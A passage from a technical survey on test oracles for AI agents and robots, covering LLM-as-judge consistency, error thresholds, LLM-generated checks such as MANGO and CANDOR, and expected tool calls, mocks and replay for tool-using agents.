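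A change in one of the model's judgements affects the memory error much more than the perception error. If one of three label distances moves from 0.30 to 0.60, the rescaled perception error rises by 0.05, because the formula averages over the objects. The memory error depends on a single judgement, so it rises from 0.20 to 0.50 if the model changes its rating of a description from "mostly consistent" to "partially consistent".

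Chen and colleagues tell the model to be "consistent and deterministic", but they do not name the model or give its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into its answers. Temperature can greatly affect how consistent the scores are. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had language models score the same material five times with identical prompts. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.89 with the temperature close to zero and 0.39 with a temperature of 0.7.

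Rewording the prompt had a large effect even at the low temperature. Subasic and colleagues compared each original prompt with four versions that people had judged to ask for much the same thing. When the models rated how much content a text shared with a reference, the task closest to CanTest's memory check, agreement across the five wordings (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.39. It was 0.47 when they rated the correctness of answers. Human raters who worked from the same sets of prompts reached 0.80. These figures may exaggerate the problem for an error measure, because Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 5.

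The choice of scale also affects scores. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked models to rate the same texts on scales that differed in one feature, such as the number of points. On average, changing one feature shifted scores by about a tenth of the full range and moved about 20% of the texts between the low, middle and high categories. Detailed rubrics did not reduce the effect. The models rated sentiment, toxicity and political leaning, which are vaguer than object labels, so the effect on CanTest could be smaller.

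*ListQA* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A language model scored 9,045 factual answers five times at a temperature of 0.7, and between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time. The average for each tested system varied by at most 0.0017, which is steady enough for ranking systems. But a capability oracle judges each step, so if scores changed for 10% to 14% of steps, the oracle could report different errors from one run to the next.

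The most relevant evidence on labels comes from *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026), a study of object detectors that can use any label. Language models judged whether a detector's label was a synonym of the annotated category, a more specific term, or the name of a different object. The main judge's agreement with a person was too low for its results to be reported (a kappa of 0.51, against a required 0.6). Kappa rose to between 0.65 and 0.80 when synonyms and more specific terms were merged, leaving only a choice between the same object and a different one. Only 50 labels were checked by hand, and only 37 were used for the second comparison.

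Language models can be very reliable at judging whether a short answer is correct. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers that a language model had marked as correct or incorrect against a reference. Kappa was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. Language models thus seem better at deciding whether a short answer matches a reference than at grading how far apart two labels are, which is what CanTest needs.

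One remedy is to use fewer levels. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) gives a label 1.0 if it is a synonym of the correct one, 0.8 if it is a broader or narrower term, and 0 otherwise. This treats "armchair" and "dining table" the same. If the model confuses synonyms with narrower terms, as the object-detector study suggests it may, the score changes by only 0.2. The drawback is that mistaking a cabinet for a refrigerator scores 0, the same as mistaking a bed for a microwave.

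Another remedy is to judge each pair of labels only once and store the result. *SHOE* (2026), a measure for systems that recognise what people are doing with objects, builds a table of similarities in advance. Several language models rate each pair of labels from 0 to 4 using dictionary definitions, and the table stores the average. CanTest could add pairs to such a table as they turn up. The distance between two labels would then stay the same, and a person could correct doubtful entries.

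A table does not work for memory because the descriptions differ each time, so the tester can instead average the scores from several wordings of the prompt. Subasic and colleagues found that this makes judgements much more stable, and that a selective version achieved 86% of the full benefit at about twice the cost of a single judgement, instead of five times. But averaging cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

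### Turning a number into an error

An oracle also needs a tolerance θ, the threshold for reporting an error. Choosing θ is easy for decision, because the deviation is either 0 or 1. The choice is less obvious for the other three capabilities. Chen and colleagues do not state any thresholds in their paper, although they mention calibrating them with human checks as future work. Anyone reproducing their results would have to look for the values in their released software.

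A threshold also has no meaning without its scale. With a threshold of 0.2, the three-object example would pass on the original scale, where its perception error is −0.23, and fail on the rescaled one, where the error is 0.38.

MoDitector gives a fuller account of its thresholds, which are 0.5 for perception, 0.1 for predicting how other vehicles will move, 0 for planning and 0.05 for control. Wang and colleagues based them on an experiment in which they added random noise to the outputs of one module at a time in 100 normal runs. Noise of up to 0.1 metres in the predicted paths made 1% of runs fail, compared with 17% for noise of up to 0.5 metres. Because the thresholds are based on how often noise causes failures, they allow deviations that rarely matter. However, they also depend on the type of noise, and random noise may do less damage than a consistent error in one direction.

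Published thresholds need checking too. MoDitector's weights reduce the score for distant objects even when the boxes are perfect. If the only other car is at 60% of the detection range and the system locates it exactly, the weight is 0.4 and the perception error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the oracle reports an error where there is none. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of objects would fix this.

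A tester can also set a threshold by having people label some steps. In an invented example, people judge six of ten plans acceptable and four bad. The acceptable plans have planning errors of 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.48, and the bad ones have errors of 0.33, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.80. The two plans at 0.33 could be the detour around the table and the plan that ends 6 metres from its target.

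| Threshold | Steps reported as errors | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but misses more real errors. No threshold classifies every step correctly, because a good plan and a bad plan both have an error of 0.33. Only a better measure, such as SDTW, could separate them.

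The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a missed error counts three times as much as a false alarm, the weighted totals for the four thresholds are 3, 2, 4 and 6, so 0.30 is best. If a false alarm counts three times as much as a missed error, the totals are 9, 6, 4 and 2, and 0.50 is best. There is reason to use a low threshold in CanTest, which tests each reported error by substitution. A false alarm leads to at least one extra rerun, but an error that the oracle misses is never tested and cannot be identified as the cause. A developer who plans to investigate every reported error by hand may prefer a higher threshold.

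Ten labelled steps are far too few to set a threshold for real use. The tester should draw steps from many runs, since neighbouring steps in one run tend to be alike. The people who label the steps should not see the error values. The tester can then check the threshold on a second set of labelled steps that were not used to set it. Each capability needs its own threshold, because a memory error of 0.30 may come from a short but accurate summary, while a rescaled perception error of 0.30 may mean that the agent missed the door.

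The threshold for memory and perception is also specific to one language model and prompt. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate the similarity of texts from 0 to 100. One comparison paired texts of 15 to 19 sentences with copies in which one sentence was negated. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of these pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, did so for 16%. Changing the rubric lowered another model's average score for negated texts from 81 to 64. A tester who replaces the model or edits the prompt therefore has to set the threshold again, ideally by scoring the same labelled steps with the new model or prompt.

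## Having language models write the checks

A tester can write a condition that must hold after each step, instead of storing an expected output and measuring the distance to it. For the walk to the bedroom, a plan might pass if its route goes through the living room and then the green door, avoids the stairs, and ends within 3 metres of the target. Any route that meets this condition passes, so the oracle no longer penalizes an agent for choosing a different good route. The tester still has to choose the 3-metre limit, but that is easier to justify than a threshold on a similarity score.

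Conditions have two drawbacks. Someone has to write them for every kind of step, and they can't supply a good plan when they reject a bad one, so a tester who wants to replace the agent's output, as in CanTest, still needs an expert model.

MANGO addresses the first drawback by having language models write the conditions. It tests robots driven by vision-language-action models. These models do not expose what they perceived or planned, so the conditions check only the state of the simulated world.

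### From one sentence to ordered checks

Valle and colleagues explain the method with the instruction "store the bottle of water in the fridge". MANGO splits an instruction into atomic tasks, which are small actions that recur in many instructions, with the objects filled in each time. This instruction needs four:

Open(Fridge), Pick(Bottle), Place(Bottle, Fridge), Close(Fridge)

The sentence does not mention opening or closing the door, so the language model has to add both from general knowledge.

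Each atomic task has its own oracle, which takes the current state s of the simulated world and returns pass or fail. For the first task it is

O_Open(Fridge)(s) = isOpen(Fridge, s)

where isOpen is a simulator function that checks the door. The oracle for Pick(Bottle) passes if the robot is holding the bottle. The one for Place(Bottle, Fridge) passes if the bottle is inside the fridge, and the one for Close(Fridge) if the door is shut.

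The four conditions can never all hold at the same moment, because the door cannot be both open and shut. The full oracle therefore specifies an order:

(O_Open ∥ O_Pick) ≺ O_Place ≺ O_Close

The sign ∥ means that the two tasks may happen in either order or at the same time, and ≺ means that everything before it must be complete before the next task begins. A two-armed robot can open the door with one hand and pick up the bottle with the other, while a one-armed robot can start with either task. Both must open the door and pick up the bottle before placing it, and must place it before closing the door.

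MANGO stores such an oracle as a structured file of steps, each containing one or more actions. A setting for the file determines whether the steps must happen in order, and a setting for each step does the same for its actions. The fridge instruction can be written as three ordered steps. The first contains Open and Pick, in any order, and the other two contain one action each.

Suppose the robot opens the fridge, picks up the bottle and drops it on the way. The checks for Open and Pick pass, but the check for Place never does, so the developer knows the run failed after the robot picked up the bottle.

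If the robot drops the bottle, picks it up again and finishes the task, all four checks pass. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that detecting repeated drops would take additional conditions. Judging how smoothly the robot moves or whether it bumps into things would also take additional conditions, along with simulator functions that measure these properties.

### Generators, assessors and a judge

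MANGO builds its oracles in three modules. The first two produce libraries that testers can reuse, and the third runs for each new instruction.

| Module | Product | Reviewers | Maximum attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A library of atomic tasks | Three assessors and a judge | 10 |
| II | An oracle for each atomic task | One assessor for each oracle, then a judge for the whole library | 10 for each oracle, then 10 for the library |
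| III | An ordered combination of checks for one instruction | Three assessors, a validation program and a judge | 25 |

In every module, the generator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, writes a candidate. Valle and colleagues class the generator as a world model, meaning a model designed to represent how physical scenes change. Small language models, called assessors, each check the candidate for one kind of fault. A reasoning model, called the judge, reads the candidate and the assessors' reports, then either accepts the candidate or returns it with instructions for changes. The process repeats until the judge accepts a candidate or the attempts run out.

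Module I extracts the atomic tasks that a set of instructions have in common. Its assessors look for tasks that combine several actions, tasks that a more general one already covers, and duplicates under different names. In one example, the generator proposed a single task, "put", and the judge had it split into picking up and placing.

Module II writes the condition for each atomic task, using a list of the simulator's functions with their descriptions and inputs. One candidate for "pick up" checked only whether the object was above a certain height. The assessor flagged that the object could be at that height without the robot holding it, or while still resting on something.

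A finished oracle for LIBERO_10, one of the two benchmarks, requires the object to be raised and in contact with the gripper. This is better, but contact is not the same as a grasp. The simulator's functions limit how precise a condition can be.

Module III chooses the atomic tasks for an instruction, puts them in order and fills in the objects. Its assessors check the order, the choice of conditions and the names of the objects. A conventional program also checks whether the simulator can run the result. In one example, the generator wrote only the name "pick_up" where the condition belonged, and the judge sent the candidate back with the full expression to insert.

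A candidate can still be wrong after all the attempts are used up. MANGO reached a limit in about 7% of its executions on each of the two benchmarks, LIBERO_10 and RoboCasa. A version with open-source models did so in 33% of executions on LIBERO_10 and 48% on RoboCasa, and its oracles ran less often.

Testers need few instructions to build the libraries of atomic tasks. Valle and colleagues searched for the smallest sets of instructions that would still produce an equivalent library, and on average reduced LIBERO_10's ten instructions to 3.1 and RoboCasa's 24 to 3.5. Many of the instructions evidently ask for the same few actions with different objects. However, one of the ten RoboCasa searches ended with 11 instructions, so a tester who starts with three or four should check that the library covers the actions needed.

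### When the checks run, and when they are any good

Valle and colleagues ran MANGO ten times on each benchmark. Their main measure was executability, the share of generated oracles that the simulator could run. They compared MANGO with a single model that went through the same three stages in one pass, without assessors, a judge or retries. They also removed parts of MANGO one at a time.

| Version | LIBERO_10 | RoboCasa |
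|---|---|---|
| MANGO | 0.790 | 0.933 |
| MANGO with open-source models | 0.513 | 0.446 |
| Single model without review | 0.113 | 0.008 |
| MANGO without the atomic-task library | 0.990 | 0.221 |
| MANGO without the oracle library | 0.360 | 0.013 |
| MANGO without the validation program | 0.470 | 0.037 |

Most of the single model's oracles that did not run had passed the wrong inputs to simulator functions. For example, checking whether one object is on another requires the name of a region of the second object, but the model often used the name of the object itself. Review prevented many of these mistakes, but the three modules took about 17 minutes on LIBERO_10, compared with about 40 seconds for the single model. The extra time matters little when a tester prepares the oracles in advance.

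Without the oracle library, Module III had to work out every condition again for each instruction, and executability on RoboCasa fell from 0.933 to 0.013. The generator often used unsuitable inputs or called functions that the simulator did not have, and in many cases it ran out of attempts before it could correct these errors.

The language-model reviewers helped less on RoboCasa than the design suggests. With the assessors and the judge but no validation program, only 0.037 of the oracles ran, hardly more than the 0.008 for a single model with no review. Without the program, the judge accepted candidates much sooner and missed faults that running them would have exposed. The reviewers helped more on LIBERO_10, where executability was still 0.470 without the program. Anyone building a similar system should start with the validation program, which also takes the fewest resources to run.

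Removing the atomic-task library raised executability on LIBERO_10 to 0.990, from 0.800 for the full system (0.790 in the main results). Valle and colleagues found that most of the oracles written without the library left out several intermediate actions and mainly checked the final state. For an instruction to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, such an oracle might check only that both end up there. These checks are easier to write, so more of them run, but they no longer help a developer find the step that went wrong.

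A check that runs is therefore not necessarily a good one. Even an oracle that always returns "pass" would have perfect executability. A developer who chose between versions by executability alone would have picked the one that had reverted to an end-state oracle.

Valle and colleagues also measured how closely the text of each oracle matched a handwritten one. This measure did detect the shrunken checks, which scored 0.687 compared with 0.912 for the full system. But it counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, so an oracle can score high even if a single wrong name stops it from running. The single model's oracles on LIBERO_10 scored 0.858, although barely one in nine ran. Comparing verdicts on actual runs is a better test, and MANGO's verdicts matched those of the benchmarks' own end-state oracles 91% of the time.

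### Oracles that inherit a fault

Researchers have studied oracles written by language models for longer in unit testing than in any other area. A unit test runs one function on a chosen input, and a line of code called an assertion compares the result with an expected value. To write the assertion, a language model needs to know what the function should do, and the function's code is often the easiest source. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 20 approaches and found that 60% put the tested function's code in the prompt. If that code is wrong, the expected value may be wrong in the same way.

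Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Consensus*, give a clear example. They present CANDOR, a system in which several language models write unit tests for Java programs. The function in the example takes a list of numbers and adds them up after changing some of them. It should square a number if its position is a multiple of 3, and cube it if its position is a multiple of 4 but not of 3. Positions start at 0. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the correct result is

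1² + 2 + 3 + 4² + 5³ = 147

A programmer wrote the second rule incorrectly, so the function never cubes anything. It returns 1 + 2 + 3 + 16 + 5 = 27, and the model that wrote the test from this code gave 27 as the expected value. A second model reviewed the test and found a missing import statement but not the wrong expected value, because it also compared the test with the faulty code.

The same thing can happen when a model only judges assertions. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model recognised correct assertions less accurately when the code it was given was faulty. The model's explanation for one rejection was that the function "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code.

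In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how common such tests are, using 145 past changes to three open-source projects. They inserted small faults that the projects' own tests did not detect, then had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

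Existing tools would normally discard even the revealing tests, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that failed so that they could count them. They also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, and between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end. A developer who later corrects the fault will see such a test fail and have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

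If a model writes the checks from a recorded run, the oracle can inherit the agent's faults in the same way. Suppose the recording shows the agent missing the green door and returning to the hallway. The model might then write a check that requires the agent to enter the hallway after the living room, and a repaired agent that goes through the door would fail. CanTest's decision oracle has a milder form of this problem, because it accepts any step that conforms to the plan, even if the plan is bad.

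MANGO avoids this danger by generating the oracle from the instruction, the objects in the scene and the simulator's functions, without using any record of what the robot did. The oracle can still contain mistakes, but they do not come from the robot being tested.

### Working from the requirement

CANDOR corrects its expected values by checking them against the written description of what the function should do. One language model turns the description into a list of requirements. Three reasoning models, called panelists, then check each assertion against the list independently. Their reasoning can be very long, so CANDOR cuts it off after 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and has another model extract each panelist's conclusion. A final model, the curator, compares the arguments and writes the corrected assertion. In the example, it replaced 27 with 147.

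Xu and colleagues tested CANDOR on 160 short Java programs and on 100 harder ones from the programming site LeetCode. The share of correct assertions was 91.0% on the short programs, 93.0% on the medium-difficulty LeetCode programs and 89.4% on the hard ones. When faults were inserted into the medium-difficulty programs, the share was only slightly lower, at 91.1%.

An earlier method that asks a single model for the whole test reached 44.3% on the short programs. That comparison flatters the panel, because the earlier method ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model. Removing parts of CANDOR is a fairer way to see what each contributes:

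| Version | Short programs | LeetCode medium | LeetCode hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel with curator | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Majority vote of three panelists | 89.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| One panelist | 82.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% |

Most of the improvement came from asking three models instead of one. The curator improved on a simple majority vote by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. The panelists clearly disagreed in more than 70% of cases, so relying on a single answer carries considerable risk.

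A panel can also agree on a mistake. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *NEXUS* that CANDOR's panelists all work from the same description with the same instructions, and that CANDOR doesn't run the assertions to check them. Their system gives four reviewers different jobs. One compares the assertion with the exact wording of the description, and another looks for unusual inputs. A third checks general properties, such as whether a sorted list contains the same items as the original, and a fourth traces a likely algorithm step by step. A language model then writes its own version of the function from the description, and NEXUS runs the assertions against it.

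With GPT-4.1-mini, NEXUS got 57.7% of the expected values right on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, compared with 46.3% for CANDOR. A panel can also lower accuracy. In the same experiments, CANDOR with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got 18.8% right on another collection, HumanEval, compared with 45.6% from asking the model once.

Running the assertions against generated code also brings back part of the original problem, because if the generated function is wrong, a correct assertion will fail and NEXUS will try to revise it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the generated code may be imperfect, but the gains in accuracy suggest that it helps more often than it misleads. Even so, the code is not an independent standard, because it comes from the same description as the assertions.

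Requirements for real software are often less precise than these programming problems. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and wrote a non-technical description of the correct behaviour and a reference oracle for each. Five language models then wrote oracles from the descriptions, without seeing the library's code.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the reference oracle in 88.9% of test cases on average, and with the program's actual behaviour in 85.9%. Three of the other four models also agreed more often with the reference oracle than with the program, by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. These differences are in the desired direction, since an oracle should follow the requirement, but they are small.

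Results depended heavily on the type of rule. All five models were perfect on a bug involving time zones, but none did well on a rule for choosing a number type by counting digits. Ma and Eistv call their study a pilot. It covered only a small number of bugs. The same people also wrote both the requirements and the reference oracles, so the requirements may have been unusually easy to match.

At first sight, *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) suggests that showing models the code is better after all. In the study, two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini, wrote assertions for 36 real Java bugs in 2,160 runs. An assertion counted as accurate if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Accuracy was 40.7% when the models saw only the test's set-up code, 40.4% when they also saw the faulty function, and 53.6% when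 they saw the whole class, the larger unit of code that contains the function.

Much of the gain came from more assertions compiling, meaning that Java could turn them into a runnable program. The share that compiled rose from 49.4% with the set-up code alone to 59.2% with the function and 76.3% with the class. Among the assertions that compiled, about 83% were accurate when the models had seen none of the tested code, compared with 68% when they had seen the function and 70% the class. The class shows which functions exist and how to call them, but it also shows the faulty behaviour. The accuracy gap may also be partly because assertions that compile without this information belong to easier bugs.

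A sensible compromise is to give the model the names, inputs and descriptions of the available functions, but not the code under test. Ma and Eistv gave their models the function's name and its input and output types. MANGO gives its generator similar information about the simulator. A tester could do the same for a navigation agent by providing the instruction and a list of functions such as "is the agent in this room?" and "does the route pass through this door?", but not the agent's own plans and actions.

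Even oracles written from the requirement can miss most hard faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had recent models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write both programs and tests. They kept only the hardest fault for each task, 6,066 in all. Depending on how they selected the tests, between 32% and 39% of these faults changed a program's output during testing. The assertions detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because most of the expected values were wrong in the tests where a fault changed the output. Hiding the code and writing the assertions from the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

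These results are compatible with CANDOR's 91% because that figure covers all assertions, including those on inputs where a fault has no effect, while Hamidi and colleagues counted a success only when an assertion caught a fault. In the example with squares and cubes, the faulty and correct versions both give 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, because it is too short to contain a number that needs cubing. An assertion copied from the faulty code would be correct for that list and count towards the 91%. Similarly, an agent's oracle could be right about hundreds of routine steps and still accept the one at which the agent missed the green door.

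## Expected outputs for agents that work with tools, code and apps

A program can compute the right route from a floor plan, but it can't compute a single right sequence of actions for an agent that issues refunds, edits code or operates phone apps. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for such agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". Acceptable responses vary between runs, and an answer that suits a product manager may not suit a technical lead. The researchers therefore call for assertions about repeated runs. For example, a tester might require an agent to find the right company policy in at least 19 of 20 runs. One failure in 20 is too many if the failure does harm, such as paying the wrong customer.

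There is also no ready-made expert to supply the right answers. A single language model often does everything in one stream of text, so it may write its plan in only half a sentence, or not at all.

Tool calls are the easiest outputs to check, because each one has a name, arguments and a result. A tester can treat calls that only read data as retrieval, the sequence of calls as the plan, and calls that change something as decisions. The tester's privileged information comes from the test database rather than a map. Whoever fills the database knows which purchase the customer means and what it cost.

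### A refund agent, step by step

In this invented example, a customer writes that one of the two mugs in order 48213 arrived broken and asks for the money back. In the test database, the order contains two mugs at $18 each and a teapot at $40, and it arrived nine days ago. The shop refunds damaged items if the customer reports them within 30 days. The agent has to look up the order and the refund rule, plan what to do, and call the issue_refund tool.

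| Capability | Output | Expected output | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Order record | Order 48213 | Exact |
| Retrieval | Refund rule | The paragraph on damaged goods, or the help page that repeats it | Set of acceptable answers |
| Planning | Order of the calls | Both lookups come before the refund, and there is exactly one refund | Condition |
| Tool call | Tool, order number and amount | issue_refund, 48213, $18.00 | Exact |
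| Tool call | Reason for the refund | Any text that mentions the damage | Condition |

The plan needs a condition because a fixed list of calls would reject some valid plans. The agent can look up the order before or after the rule, and may reasonably check the delivery record too. A language model could write the condition, as in MANGO.

Whether a check can be exact depends on the request. If the customer had asked only for "something to make up for it", a refund, a new mug or store credit might all be acceptable, so the check on the tool call would also need a set of acceptable calls.

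Even an exact check does not show which step went wrong. Suppose the agent retrieves order 48231 by mistake, finds a vase at $25, and refunds $25. The refund call is wrong according to the database, but it follows correctly from the record the agent had. To test the refund call separately from the retrieval, the tester has to give the agent the right record first.

### Fixing everything except the part under test

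Software testers use mocks, which are stand-ins that return prepared replies. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) apply mocks to agents at BMW. They record each model call, memory access and tool call in a trace, use mocks to make the model's replies repeatable, and write assertions about what the trace must contain.

In one test, a driver gives a new phone number and asks the agent to update the account. The trace must show that the agent fetched the customer's details and then called the update tool with the right customer ID and the new number. The test doesn't check the wording of the agent's reply, so it also works in German or Chinese once someone has translated the driver's message.

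A second test mocks the opening of a conversation, in which the agent greets the driver and diagnoses the car. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tires. The trace must then contain a booking for appointment IX94 with the reason "install winter tires". The test can check the appointment number exactly, but if it compares the reason word for word, it will reject "fit winter tires".

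Mocks can also give testers an expected output when no expert is available to provide one. Kohl and colleagues test an agent that diagnoses failures in cloud services. They script its tools' replies to describe a fault they have chosen, such as a changed firewall rule, so they know the right diagnosis without having to break a real service.

However, Kohl and colleagues warn that if every part is a mock, the test no longer shows whether the parts work together. They report that their tests make it faster to find causes, but they have not measured the benefit.

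Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, measured what happens when a test replaces too much of a run with recorded outputs. Their software records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay the run, using recorded outputs for some steps and running others live with new code.

In one of their six simulated incidents, an agent uses the order number as the refund amount. In the example above, it would refund $48,213 for a mug. The replay supplies the model's recorded call, including the wrong amount, and runs the refund tool live. The repaired tool caps refunds, and the test passes if the cap blocks the payment.

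Chawla and Koul compared this partial replay with a test that takes every output from the recording. The refund tool never runs in that fully recorded test, so the result is the recorded overpayment whether or not the tool has a cap. In all six incidents, the test rejected the faulty code, the repaired code and a harmless edit. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The partial replay detected 51 of them, and the fully recorded test detected none. Most of the changes the partial replay missed did not alter the result for the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have detected them.

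The expected output in these tests is only that the tool refuses a dangerous call. With a $100 cap, an agent could still mistake order number 42 for the amount and refund $42 for an $18 mug. The tests also assume that the model makes a mistake, so they check the code around the model and not the model's choice of amount.

### Freezing what each stage does today

Another way to get expected outputs is to save what each stage of a working agent produces now and report any later change. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) does this for an agent that takes food and drink orders. The tests cover only stages that run without a language model, such as matching a customer's words to a menu item, deciding whether to escalate a request, and recalculating the price. Of the 238 cases, the 225 that test individual stages ran in 2.39 seconds, while the median live conversation took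 73 seconds.

To see whether the tests could locate a fault, Zhang, Wang and Lei broke one stage at a time. For six of the seven faults, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. As expected, the pass rate for the broken stage's own tests fell much more, by 25 to 91 points. The tests for other stages mostly still passed, which is the more useful result for locating the fault.

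The seventh fault, in the stage that identifies menu items, affected nine groups of tests because later stages depend on knowing what the customer ordered. Missing a green door in CanTest similarly affects other capabilities.

Saved outputs may be wrong. If the agent already confused two kinds of coffee when the developers saved its outputs, an agent that told them apart would fail the tests. Unit tests that language models write from faulty code have a similar problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei therefore call their suite a drift detector, not a correctness oracle. Someone has to check each saved output before it can serve as an expected output.

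The suite also did much worse on real faults than on invented ones. After the developers changed the rules for confirming orders, the agent began failing to place orders that customers had explicitly confirmed. This happened in about half of the rounds in the affected period, and only human reviewers noticed. The tests for choosing tools should have caught the fault, but they contained no cases. When Zhang, Wang and Lei put two other past faults back into the agent, no saved output changed.

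The suite labels a stage with no tests "uncovered", a practice worth copying because a simple average would hide the gap. The uncovered stages included tool choice and memory, two of the capabilities that agent testers most want to check.

### Reference tool calls

For stages that do use a language model, benchmark designers write the expected outputs in advance as a list of correct tool calls for each request. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark that scored separate abilities in this way, dividing tool use into instruction following, planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding and review. It has 23,305 test cases, with an average of 5.8 calls for each request, according to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025).

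According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), T-Eval scores planning by comparing the set of tools in the agent's plan with a reference set, and reasoning by comparing the agent's next call at each step with the expected one. Both references serve as capability oracles, though they aren't called that. Their weakness is that a good agent may take a different path from the reference.

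For *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed duplicate tools so that each request would have one correct set of calls. The benchmark stores independent calls as an unordered set, so an agent can search for flights and hotels in either order. Calls that depend on each other are stored as a chain. It scores the choice of tools, the arguments and the final answer separately.

The separate scores show differences that a single verdict would hide. On indirectly worded requests, Claude 3.7, now an old model, chose exactly the right set of tools only 13.5% of the time, but on average its calls included 55.4% of the tools it needed. Exact matching also fails an agent for a harmless extra call. One model, asked to describe Zurich's airport, also fetched a list of every airport code in the world, which was wasteful but did not necessarily make the answer wrong. A real company may well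 have two tools that can each look up an order, so a tester there cannot assume that only one set of tools is correct.

Later benchmarks score more parts of the tool call separately. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) measures how many of the reference tools the agent found by searching, how many it called, and how many of the reference calls it made with the right arguments. For instance, an agent asked to verify an email address has to find a tool called Blaze Verify, which the request doesn't name. Separate scores show whether the agent never found the tool and needs a better search, or found it but entered the wrong address, which requires a different fix.

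Testers can also give credit for what a call achieves. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has 191 long tasks and links each tool call to the evidence the task requires. Earlier calls that help the agent find the evidence also count. With this kind of scoring, a refund agent could get credit whether it finds the order by its number or by the customer's email address.

A third option is to show the reference to a language model and let it judge the agent's calls. *CIPO* (2026) instructs the judge to treat the reference as "only one possible solution path", and *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses similar instructions. *Choosing Before Acting* also has the judge rate the choice of tools, their order and the use of their results separately. This approach accepts more good solutions, but the verdict depends on the judge, and Subasic and colleagues found that rewording a judge's prompt can change its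 scores considerably. In a study by He and colleagues, a judge that was not shown any reference gave higher average scores to the models that matched the reference more often. This supports using a judge to rank models, but it is little evidence that the judge is right about a particular run.

### Searching for a solution that works

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, used an AI agent to find reference solutions. They wanted to know which Android phone tasks an agent could complete by typing commands instead of tapping the screen. They took the tasks from two existing benchmarks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, where each task comes with a verifier, a program that checks the phone's final state or the agent's answer. They therefore already had an end-state oracle and needed steps that would satisfy it.

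For each task, they went through the following loop up to five times:

1. A separate agent, Claude Code, receives material that the tested agents never see. This includes records of earlier attempts at the same task, the instructions those agents had, and documentation for the simulated phone and its tools.
2. It reads the earlier attempts, notes which steps worked, and lists the mistakes that recurred, such as using the wrong unit of time.
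3. It proposes the shortest sequence of commands that it expects to pass.
4. It runs the whole sequence on a freshly reset container, an isolated copy of the test environment, and records each output and the verifier's result.
5. A human reviewer accepts the sequence or sends it back with general advice, for example that it forgot to restart the app. The reviewer may not reveal the expected answer or how the verifier works.

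A sequence that passed the verifier also had to pass a review. It could not use the verifier's code or hidden answer files, and it had to compute any answer from data on the phone. For example, an agent could not just type in a correct total it had seen in an earlier record. Three outside professionals then each reran and inspected every accepted solution, and a task counted as solvable only if all three approved.

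The loop produced solutions for 103 of 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of 117 MobileWorld tasks. Gu and colleagues also wrote 45 tasks, such as deleting every file of one type or listing the three largest categories of spending, and found solutions for all of them. Most of the unsolved tasks required the agent to see something or to use the camera or microphone. Others needed information that appears only on the screen, such as the walking time in Google Maps.

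Gu and colleagues excluded a MobileWorld task about sorting photos of food, which shows why people had to review the results. The task's verifier checks only the endings of the file names, which happen to match what is in the pictures, so a sequence of commands could pass without identifying any food.

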